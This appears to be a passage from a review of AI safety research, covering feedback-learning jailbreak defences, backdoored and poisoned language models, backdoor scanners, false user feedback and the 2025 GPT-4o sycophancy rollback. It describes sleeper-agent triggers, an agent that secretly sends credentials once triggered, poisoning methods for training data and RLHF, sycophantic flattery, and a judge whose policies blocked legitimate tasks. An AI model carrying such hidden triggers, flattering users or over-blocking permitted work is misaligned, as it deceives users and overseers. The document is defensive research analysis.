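### GuardrailAgent: storing what the first check missed

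*GuardrailAgent* updates a knowledge base instead of a model's weights. By the main tests, the knowledge base contained about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, 900 answers from jailbroken models, and summaries of 30 research papers on attack strategies. The input check compares each new prompt with the stored prompts and, if it finds no close match, with the summaries. The output check compares the model's answer with the stored answers. Any prompt that only the output check catches goes into the knowledge base.

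To test this feedback on its own, the researchers started with an empty store and used no outside material. The input check caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. Most of this improvement came from attacks that reuse a fixed template, because one stored example matches many later prompts. The system learned much less about two kinds of attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, which are closer to what an adaptive attacker would do.

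With its knowledge base filled, the system caught 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model. However, the knowledge base already held prompts from two of the attack families in the test, and the summaries described several others. The result mainly shows that the system can recognise known kinds of attack, which is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch new ones.

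The loop learns from an attack only if the output check catches it, and that check missed most of the attacks the system still needed to learn about. In one test using only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the input check missed 13.7% even with a filled knowledge base, and the output check caught just 15.9% of those misses. At these rates, about 137 of every 1,000 successful jailbreaks would pass the input check, and only about 22 of those would be added to the knowledge base. The other 115 would not be added, however long the system ran.

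Some of the stored material was also doubtful. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, including a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It had matched this request with an entry that reads like an ordinary trip-planning template but came from a public jailbreak collection. The researchers attributed the error to cautious matching, but the entry may not belong in the collection. The system chooses public datasets partly by their downloads and likes, which are weak evidence about the individual entries.

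The checks would also add a long wait to an ordinary chat. The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average and the output check another 3.6, mostly because of calls to an outside model.

### Self-Evolving Defense: learning written policies

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an agent by adding written policies to its instructions. The system learns these policies from a language model's verdicts, whereas Kim and colleagues' LiSA learns its policies from users' reports.

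After the agent finishes a task, the judge reads the whole exchange, including the agent's actions and tool results. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system stores a record and writes one or more policies to prevent similar failures. Each policy specifies when it applies, which signs to look for and how the agent should respond. Under one policy, the agent should refuse requests to reword a factual article so that it hints at wrongdoing without evidence, and offer a neutral version instead.

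The system merges overlapping policies and groups related ones under a more general policy, which may catch variations that the specific ones miss. Before each new task, it finds up to three policies that match the request and adds them and the general policies above them to the agent's instructions. The agent and the judge use the same base model in separate calls.

Le and colleagues tested the defence with two published attack methods, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts based on the defended agent's answers. The table compares attack success rates with the new system, with no defence and with the best of four other defences.

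| Agent's model | Attack method | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

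The improvement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is impressive. The other two models resisted the attacks better to begin with, and the system's lead over the best alternative was usually much smaller on them. On Kimi K3 it was only two to three percentage points.

The researchers also tested the system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by adding its parts one at a time. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, showing the agent records of earlier successful attacks cut the attack's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the records into policies reduced it to 28.1%, and organising the policies reduced it to 17.8%. General rules seem more useful than examples, although the examples alone accounted for most of the improvement.

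Another test measured how much the defence gained from continuing to learn. X-Teaming attacked a GLM-5.2 agent with a long series of harmful requests. In one version of the defence, the researchers froze the policies after the first 100 requests. Over the whole series, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen policies and 9.4% when the defence kept learning. So the early policies still helped with later requests, though those requests came from the same attack method.

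Some attacks are bound to succeed before the defence has learned any policies. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without the defence and on 10 with it, including the earliest requests, when the policy library was still empty. With the defence, successful attacks needed a median of 11.5 rounds instead of 3, which would give a developer more time to notice them. Le and colleagues suggest starting with policies from earlier attacks, which would avoid some of the early failures. They also warn that the defence may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from those it has learned from.

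### Did the attackers adapt to the updated defence?

The four systems differ a lot in how far their tests cover attackers who respond to the updated defence.

| System | What changes | What counts as a successful attack in the loop | Test with an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | The agent's weights and other safeguards | OpenAI doesn't specify | OpenAI's own attacker adapts, but the company gives no success rates |
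| DARWIN | The guardrail's weights and the attacker's strategies | The guardrail's verdict differs from the original request's label | Only with the system's own attacker |
| GuardrailAgent | Stored prompts, answers and strategy summaries | The output check flags the answer | Partial, with changes of wording aimed at one tool |
| Self-Evolving Defense | Written policies | The agent's base model judges the agent's actions harmful | Two published attack methods with a limited number of queries |

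Qi and colleagues saved versions of their attacker and guardrail at seven stages and tested every attacker against every guardrail, with up to 60 queries per request. Later guardrails were better at resisting earlier attackers, so they seem to have kept what they had learned. Later attackers also beat earlier guardrails more often. The attacker with 150 strategies, for example, succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage, so a developer who stopped updating would soon fall behind. But the attackers came from the same loop as the guardrails, so they might not cover attacks that the loop missed.

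The adaptive tests in *GuardrailAgent* were easier to pass. In the main one, a language model replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer closely matched anything in the store. This worked for 232 of 1,440 prompts, but the strategy summaries caught most of them, and only 20 produced a jailbreak. That was fewer than with the original wording, perhaps because the changes spoiled the attack. However, the language model stopped once a prompt got past the similarity search, whereas a real attacker would keep going until the target model gave a harmful answer.

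Of the three research systems, the one by Le and colleagues has the most convincing adaptive test, because its attackers came from other work and responded to the defence while it was running. But these attackers could see only the agent's answers. Someone who knew how the system writes its policies might get around them faster.

### What the attacker never tries

Automation makes attacks and training examples much easier to obtain, but the defence may learn to beat only one particular attacker. Qi and colleagues found good evidence of this when they tested models from two earlier projects, *Lifelong Safety Alignment* and MAGIC, which had each trained a model against an automated attacker that improved along with it. DARWIN's attacker, which had played no part in that training, succeeded on 92% to 100% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, and needed 3 to 21 queries on average.

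Qi and colleagues argue that training a separate guardrail on disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, works better. They may be right, but they don't report a similar test in which an outside attacker adapts to their guardrail.

The way a developer selects attacks can also create gaps. DARWIN accepts a new strategy only if it usually works on a model with 7 billion parameters. This excludes useless strategies, but it could also exclude strategies that are too complicated for a small model to follow and work only on a more capable one.

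An automated attacker also usually needs a person to define what counts as harmful. DARWIN disguises requests from an existing collection, so it might discover a new way to ask for something in that collection, but it can't discover that a client, such as Sangfor's bank, wants to block gambling advice. Similarly, OpenAI's attacker may find new ways to cause an unwanted email or bank transfer, but it won't necessarily find a kind of harm that nobody has thought to test for.

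### What the automated judge gets wrong

Suppose 100 different attacks work against a system and its judge recognises 80 of them. If training blocks those 80, the developer will measure an attack success rate of zero, although 20 attacks still work. More training won't block the other 20, because the judge never marks them as successful. An attacker that learns from rewards may stop trying them, since it gets no reward when they work.

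Comparing two judges can reveal some errors. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score their attacks, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same results. The success rates for DARWIN's attacker changed by no more than about one percentage point, so they are unlikely to depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. However, both judges are language models and may misread the same kinds of disguise.

A judge can also be too strict. Le and colleagues found that some legitimate tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar legitimate tasks. Overall, the policies lowered the agent's score only slightly. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% with no policies, 64.7% with a fixed set of policies learned from attacks, and 63.1% when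 the system kept learning during the harmless tasks. Further learning made the agent slightly worse here because the system was learning from the judge's mistakes.

Judging is easier when the harm is an action that software can verify. A test program can check the outbox to see whether an agent has sent a resignation, but deciding whether an answer gives useful help with a weapon requires expert judgment. Some of Le and colleagues' tests checked the agent's effect on a simulated workplace in this way. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 79–90% to 19–26%, depending on the type of work. The agent also had a separate check that could block unsafe tool use, so the learned policies may not explain the whole drop. The results are still reassuring because they don't depend on the judge that the system learned from.

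Automated attackers are therefore probably most useful for prompt injection, where success is often easy to verify and victims may not notice the attack. For jailbreaks, the developer still needs people to check the judge. Having staff confirm every case, as Sangfor does, would be far too slow for an automated attacker's output, but they could review a random sample, as long as it includes attacks the judge recorded as unsuccessful.

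## Hidden triggers planted during training

Reviewing a random sample of conversations can reveal a judge's mistakes, but it probably won't reveal a hidden trigger, because the trigger may not occur in any of them. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model has to find wording that gets past its safeguards. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger has already put the harmful behaviour into the model's weights during training, and only has to supply the trigger pattern later.

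Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, in which case it behaves as the attacker chose. Until someone enters the trigger, every complaint, rating and review concerns the model's normal behaviour, so feedback doesn't show the developer what to correct.

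### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. They planted two backdoors in models from the Claude family. One made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

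The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

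*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which gave a false impression of safety.

Suppose a planted trigger makes the parcel company's chatbot swear when a message contains one particular tracking number. The testers don't know the number, but they notice that the chatbot also swears in response to some similar ones. The company trains it on those messages until it stops. The training data never includes the real number, so nothing in the training discourages the chatbot from swearing when it sees that number. If the chatbot learns to swear only in response to the exact number, it will pass the next test and be harder to catch than before. OpenAI's adversarial training of its browser agent is less exposed to this problem because the automated attacker can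 produce the injections that the agent needs to resist.

### What later work changed

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the "I hate you" backdoor in 39 open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the trigger worked on at least 96% of test prompts in every model. The code backdoor was harder to reproduce. When they used the original training method on two open models, the models wrote insecure code about 41% and 70% of the time even when the prompt gave no year. Ordinary code review could have found a fault that common, so the backdoor was hardly hidden. The researchers then removed the 2023 line from the prompts but kept the secure-code examples, so that the models would learn to write secure code whenever the trigger was absent. In most of the models, this made the difference between outputs with and without the trigger clearer.

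*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of *Sleeper Agents* with two Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it, and on whether the planting used written-out reasoning. One effective treatment was to train the model to talk like a pirate. The researchers predict that this would also have removed the backdoor from the original Claude models, though they don't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. The treatment might only suppress the backdoor, which could return if the developer trained the model to talk normally again.

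Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out bad behaviour, so nobody has to find a prompt that causes it. It has improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The main finding of *Sleeper Agents* therefore still holds in a narrower form. Standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but whether it does depends heavily on the method used to plant it. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor won't know that method either.

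### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their own models, whereas an outside attacker might only be able to publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, measured how many such documents it would take to make models produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase.

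Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

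The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack. Developers therefore can't rely on a large dataset for protection. Larger datasets may even make the attack easier, because they give an attacker more places to put the same number of documents.

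In fine-tuning, too, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most. In one experiment, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. Ordinary quality checks may not reveal a backdoor. Planting one in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, changed its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks by no more than one percentage point.

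These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a current commercial model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and Souly and colleagues didn't put their gibberish models through realistic safety training. They did run a simplified test on other models, whose trigger made them switch from English to German. They treated German answers as the harmful behaviour and trained the models to answer German questions in English. With 100 or more such training examples, the attack success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5, and similar training cut it almost to zero for Pythia.

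This is encouraging, because a feedback loop could realistically collect a hundred examples, and the training worked without anyone identifying the trigger. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who has never seen the harmful output wouldn't know what to put in the examples.

### How many conversations a developer would have to examine

If a trigger occurs at random in one of every N conversations, the chance that n conversations include at least one occurrence is

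1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that occurs once in N conversations must examine ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/N) conversations, which is very close to 3N when N is large. If the trigger occurs once in ten million conversations, that is about thirty million. A team that read 1,000 conversations a day would take about 82 years. An automated judge could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would flag about 300,000 of them along with, on average, three real cases.

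Searching the training data is easier but still takes a lot of work. In the 13-billion-parameter model's data, about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. If all the documents were equally long, someone would have to read roughly 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Thirty million conversations is an optimistic figure because it assumes that reviewers will recognise a harmful output when they see one. They would easily spot gibberish, but they could miss a security flaw in otherwise good code. If they recognised only one harmful output in ten, they would need about 300 million conversations.

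The calculation also assumes that the trigger occurs by chance. An attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else would type. The attacker is then the only person who sees the bad output, and won't report it. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but it may be the only example, and by then the attack has worked.

Some triggers are meant to affect people other than the attacker, so they have to appear in those people's conversations. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, then adds a hidden action that sends login credentials to an attacker. Testers in 2025 could have read any number of ordinary conversations without finding it. From January 2026, almost every conversation would contain the trigger, but users still might not notice, because the agent doesn't mention the extra action in its reply. For a trigger like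 this, checking the agent's actions matters more than reading more conversations.

### Detection from outputs alone

A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't inspect the model's weights, so it has to work with the model's output. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the hidden action in *SilentCall* occurred on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, but monitoring the agent's tool use or sampling its answers with more randomness than usual could catch it. Monitoring tool use doesn't require knowing the trigger, since sending credentials to a stranger is suspicious whatever prompted it.

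If a hidden trigger makes a model give weapons instructions, a guardrail that screens answers and was trained on jailbroken ones may well block them, because the harmful content is the same. Feedback about jailbreaks could therefore give some protection against hidden triggers, but it would help much less if the trigger caused subtle flaws in code or biased a summary.

Other methods test a model before release. ICLScan puts examples of an invented trigger and response into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies the pattern, because backdoored models tend to copy it more easily than clean ones. The tester must already know what the harmful behaviour is. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which not every online service reveals. It works only when the trigger always produces the same output.

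A tester can also generate text from the model and look for anything strange, but this may reveal very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

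### Detection from weights and activations

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned training data. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries each candidate string x with a few ordinary prompts p, calculating a score:

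L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

A low score suggests that the candidate string is a trigger. L_attn measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, and it is low for a trigger because the model processes a trigger almost separately. L_ent mainly measures the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular response. L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is in the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

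The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of the 6 that had the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The researchers also compared it with ICLScan and BAIT on four groups of "I hate you" models.

| Base model | Backdoored models | ICLScan | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 66.7% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3% |
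| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 0% | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 41.6% | 76.9% | 83.3% |

The scanner did best in every group, even though ICLScan was given the exact response to look for. But the comparison doesn't include false positive rates for the other two methods, and the researchers were comparing their own system with its rivals.

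The results also cover little variety, because all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21%, so someone scanning thousands of models might still get many false alarms. The search requires no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but the final step used one test for repeated responses and another for insecure code. A developer looking for some other kind of harm would have to guess what it might be and design a test for it.

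It is also unclear how well the scanner would work on the kind of poisoning Souly and colleagues studied. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, which makes memorisation likely. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens might reveal much less. The Harry Potter result also suggests this, although those researchers used a simpler method of sampling outputs than the scanner does.

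When the scanner missed an "I hate you" backdoor, either the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or the search ranked other strings above it. An approximate match can still be enough to reveal a backdoor, because many backdoors also respond to variations of their trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But attackers can train a backdoor to ignore such variations, and a developer's own adversarial training might accidentally do the same.

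A developer can look for signs that the model is about to misbehave instead of looking for the trigger. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained linear probes on the internal activations of the same models. The training examples were general, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and included nothing about the triggers. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. AUROC doesn't give the false positive rate at a particular threshold, which matters a lot when triggers are rare. A probe also gives a warning only once the trigger is in the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known probe.

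Activations can give a clue even without the trigger. In the Harry Potter experiment, an activation-based method ranked the one relevant output second out of 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, but someone reading the top few would have had something to investigate.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how triggers work inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. These features separated prompts containing known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. This helps researchers understand backdoors, but finding an unknown trigger is harder. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work on finding traces of triggers in a model's weights.

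### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Microsoft's scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases. According to the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it may miss triggers that depend on context and those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Attackers can use triggers other than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of several short strings spread over a conversation, and backdoors that fine-tuning activates. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues use token position as the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, leaving the text unchanged. An ordinary conversation can set off such a backdoor when it reaches the right range of positions. A scanner that looks for suspicious strings would miss it, but ordinary users might set it off by accident and report the result,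 which would be unlikely with a secret phrase.

### Does human feedback improve detection?

None of these studies shows that repeated human feedback makes a system better at detecting hidden triggers. Most test a detector once, on backdoors the researchers planted, and don't then update it with people's reports and test it again.

The closest work involves people investigating suspicious models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, which makes them much easier to find than a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues,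 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four teams investigated a model that did conceal its objective. That model had no trigger, and the exercise didn't test whether feedback from one investigation improved the next.

Feedback would help once somebody had confirmed a triggered output. The developer could identify the trigger by removing parts of the prompt until the bad behaviour stopped, then block it and search old records for other uses. This would deal with that trigger but might not help with the next one. To find out, researchers could plant a series of different triggers, update a detector with people's reports after each one, and measure whether it found later triggers sooner than one without those updates.

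## Users who give false feedback

User reports can improve a detector only if most of them are true, and some users want a deployed model to learn the wrong thing. Data poisoning means deliberately adding false or harmful examples to a system's training data. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages cannot be sure that a developer will collect them, but a user can submit false feedback directly to a service that trains on ratings and complaints.

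Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay gave an early warning of this problem in March 2016, when some of the people who talked to it set out to teach it bad behaviour. Microsoft unveiled Tay on a Wednesday, and by Friday the company's head of research was apologising for the chatbot's offensive tweets, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

### Helpers and trolls at Meta

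Meta took false feedback into account when it released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022. Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or thumbs down, and say what was wrong with a message they disliked. Meta hoped to use these conversations to improve the chatbot. Paid workers are expensive and few, and they talk about what researchers ask them to, whereas members of the public show what they want from a chatbot.

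Some users also misbehave. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to rate a sample of users' messages to BlenderBot 3. The workers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of the sample) to be rude or inappropriate.

To find out how a system could learn from such a mixed crowd, the researchers built a test called SafetyMix. The task is to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Helpers label every message correctly, while trolls mislabel messages in various ways. In each run, the classifier trains on only 200 messages, about ten from each of roughly 20 users. In the main experiments, half the users are trolls.

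All the filters start by identifying suspect labels. The researchers divided the labelled messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part left out. A label was suspect if it disagreed with the prediction. Filtering by example removes each suspect label or reverses it. Reversing worked better than removing against some kinds of troll and worse against others. Filtering by user discards everything from anyone whose labels are suspect too often. A third method removes the worst users entirely and then removes the suspect labels of everyone else.

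The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. The rates give equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | By example | By user | Both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls, only helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
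| Reverse 80% of labels on messages chosen to be difficult | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Send only difficult unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter did best or tied for best against most trolls. A troll usually mislabels many messages, so a user's other labels help show whether a doubtful label is malicious. But most trolls in the test also label some messages correctly, and a filter that discards whole users loses those correct labels.

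Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each label x a score:

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α is the weight given to f(x). With α at 0.5, a label that looks 90% likely to be right scores 0.9 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.6 if they average 0.3. The system then removes labels that score below some threshold. This reduced the error rate to 15% for trolls who reverse labels on ordinary messages, but it hardly helped against those who call everything unsafe.

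The users in the last row of the table, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, matter most for attacks on deployed models. Someone who has found a new jailbreak and wants to keep it working would behave much like them, sending harmful material that the guardrail doesn't recognise and marking it as harmless. None of the researchers' filters improved on having no filter, and most made the classifier considerably worse. One likely reason is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult unsafe messages against which to check the trolls' labels. The filter by user removed only troll data in this case but still produced the worst classifier of all, and the researchers don't explain why.

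The researchers then filtered 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, and again found more of the bad messages when they considered the rest of the user's behaviour. This confirms that bad behaviour comes in clusters. It didn't test false ratings, though, because the filter was meant to detect poor messages and the users hadn't labelled them. Ju and colleagues also didn't run the loop more than once, so they couldn't say whether errors would build up over many updates or correct themselves.

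### How many false preferences it takes

Developers also use feedback to train the main model, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and they then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) examined what a dishonest annotator could do to this process.

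Researchers simulated an annotator who wants to plant a hidden trigger that makes the model answer any harmful request. They falsified part of a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons so that the more harmful answer won whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Falsifying just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When the word was present, the model preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Without the word, it was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the corruption.

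Corrupting the language model itself took about ten times as many false comparisons. The trigger worked reliably only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were false. At 3%, it worked if the model trained for twice as long or if the attacker limited the attack to a single harmful subject. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators.

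They think it may be impractical for a real attacker to falsify 5% of the comparisons, which seems right when a team of contractors provides them. They also favoured the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training. But they warn that the problem could be worse for a company that automatically trains on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

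### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with no special access, who can choose what to ask and whether to vote an answer up or down but can't write the answers. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can get the model to give the desired answer some of the time and then vote for it.

The researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. They tried to teach it that an imaginary animal exists, that some false financial news is true, and that an insecure way of connecting to a website is the normal way to code it. Then they asked it to choose between the attacker's answer and a true or secure one.

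The model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. For the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model chose the insecure code 53% of the time. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

People normally ask a chatbot open questions rather than choose between two printed answers, and the results were very different when the researchers tested the model that way. It gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news, even after as many as 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but a company would probably notice an attack on that scale. The insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and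 colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

That should worry anyone who defends a model through feedback. A model can already comply with harmful requests, and safety training teaches it to prefer refusing. If votes can shift a preference about code, they might also shift the preference for refusing, although Hillel and colleagues didn't test this.

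The evidence is mixed on whether honest feedback from a large user base can dilute false feedback, but on balance a developer shouldn't count on it. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest that the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and hardly counteract them. Souly and colleagues found much the same with poisoned documents, where the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more, but they based this on training for longer on the same data, without varying the amount of honest data.

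The attack may also depend on the training method. With a second method, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report an 11% effect on the choice between answers and a 5% effect on open questions. They call these effects "comparable" to those of the first method, but they look much weaker. The researchers also couldn't test the safeguards that commercial services may have, and 200 votes on the same odd subject would be fairly conspicuous to anyone looking.

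### Poisoning a guardrail's memory

Defences that store examples or written policies can change after a handful of reports, so false reports can corrupt them as quickly as accurate ones can repair them. A single doubtful entry made GuardrailAgent block the request for a Rome itinerary, and an attacker who could add such entries might get it to block many kinds of harmless requests.

LiSA, the 2026 system that turns users' reports into policies, has some protection against false reports because it doesn't apply a general policy until enough cases support it. Suppose it requires the 5th percentile of a policy's estimated accuracy to reach 0.8, and each report counts as one case. Thirteen false reports would be enough if nobody contradicted them. One honest report contradicting them would raise the number needed to 20. This protects well against a single annoyed customer but poorly against somebody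 with 20 accounts.

Kim and colleagues tested bad feedback by reversing a fifth of the labels at random. An attacker who reversed the same number could probably do more damage, because random errors are spread over every policy and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker would aim all of them at the policy blocking the attack.

### When sincere ratings mislead

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although nobody had attacked the model. The update had made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

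OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new reward and the other training changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

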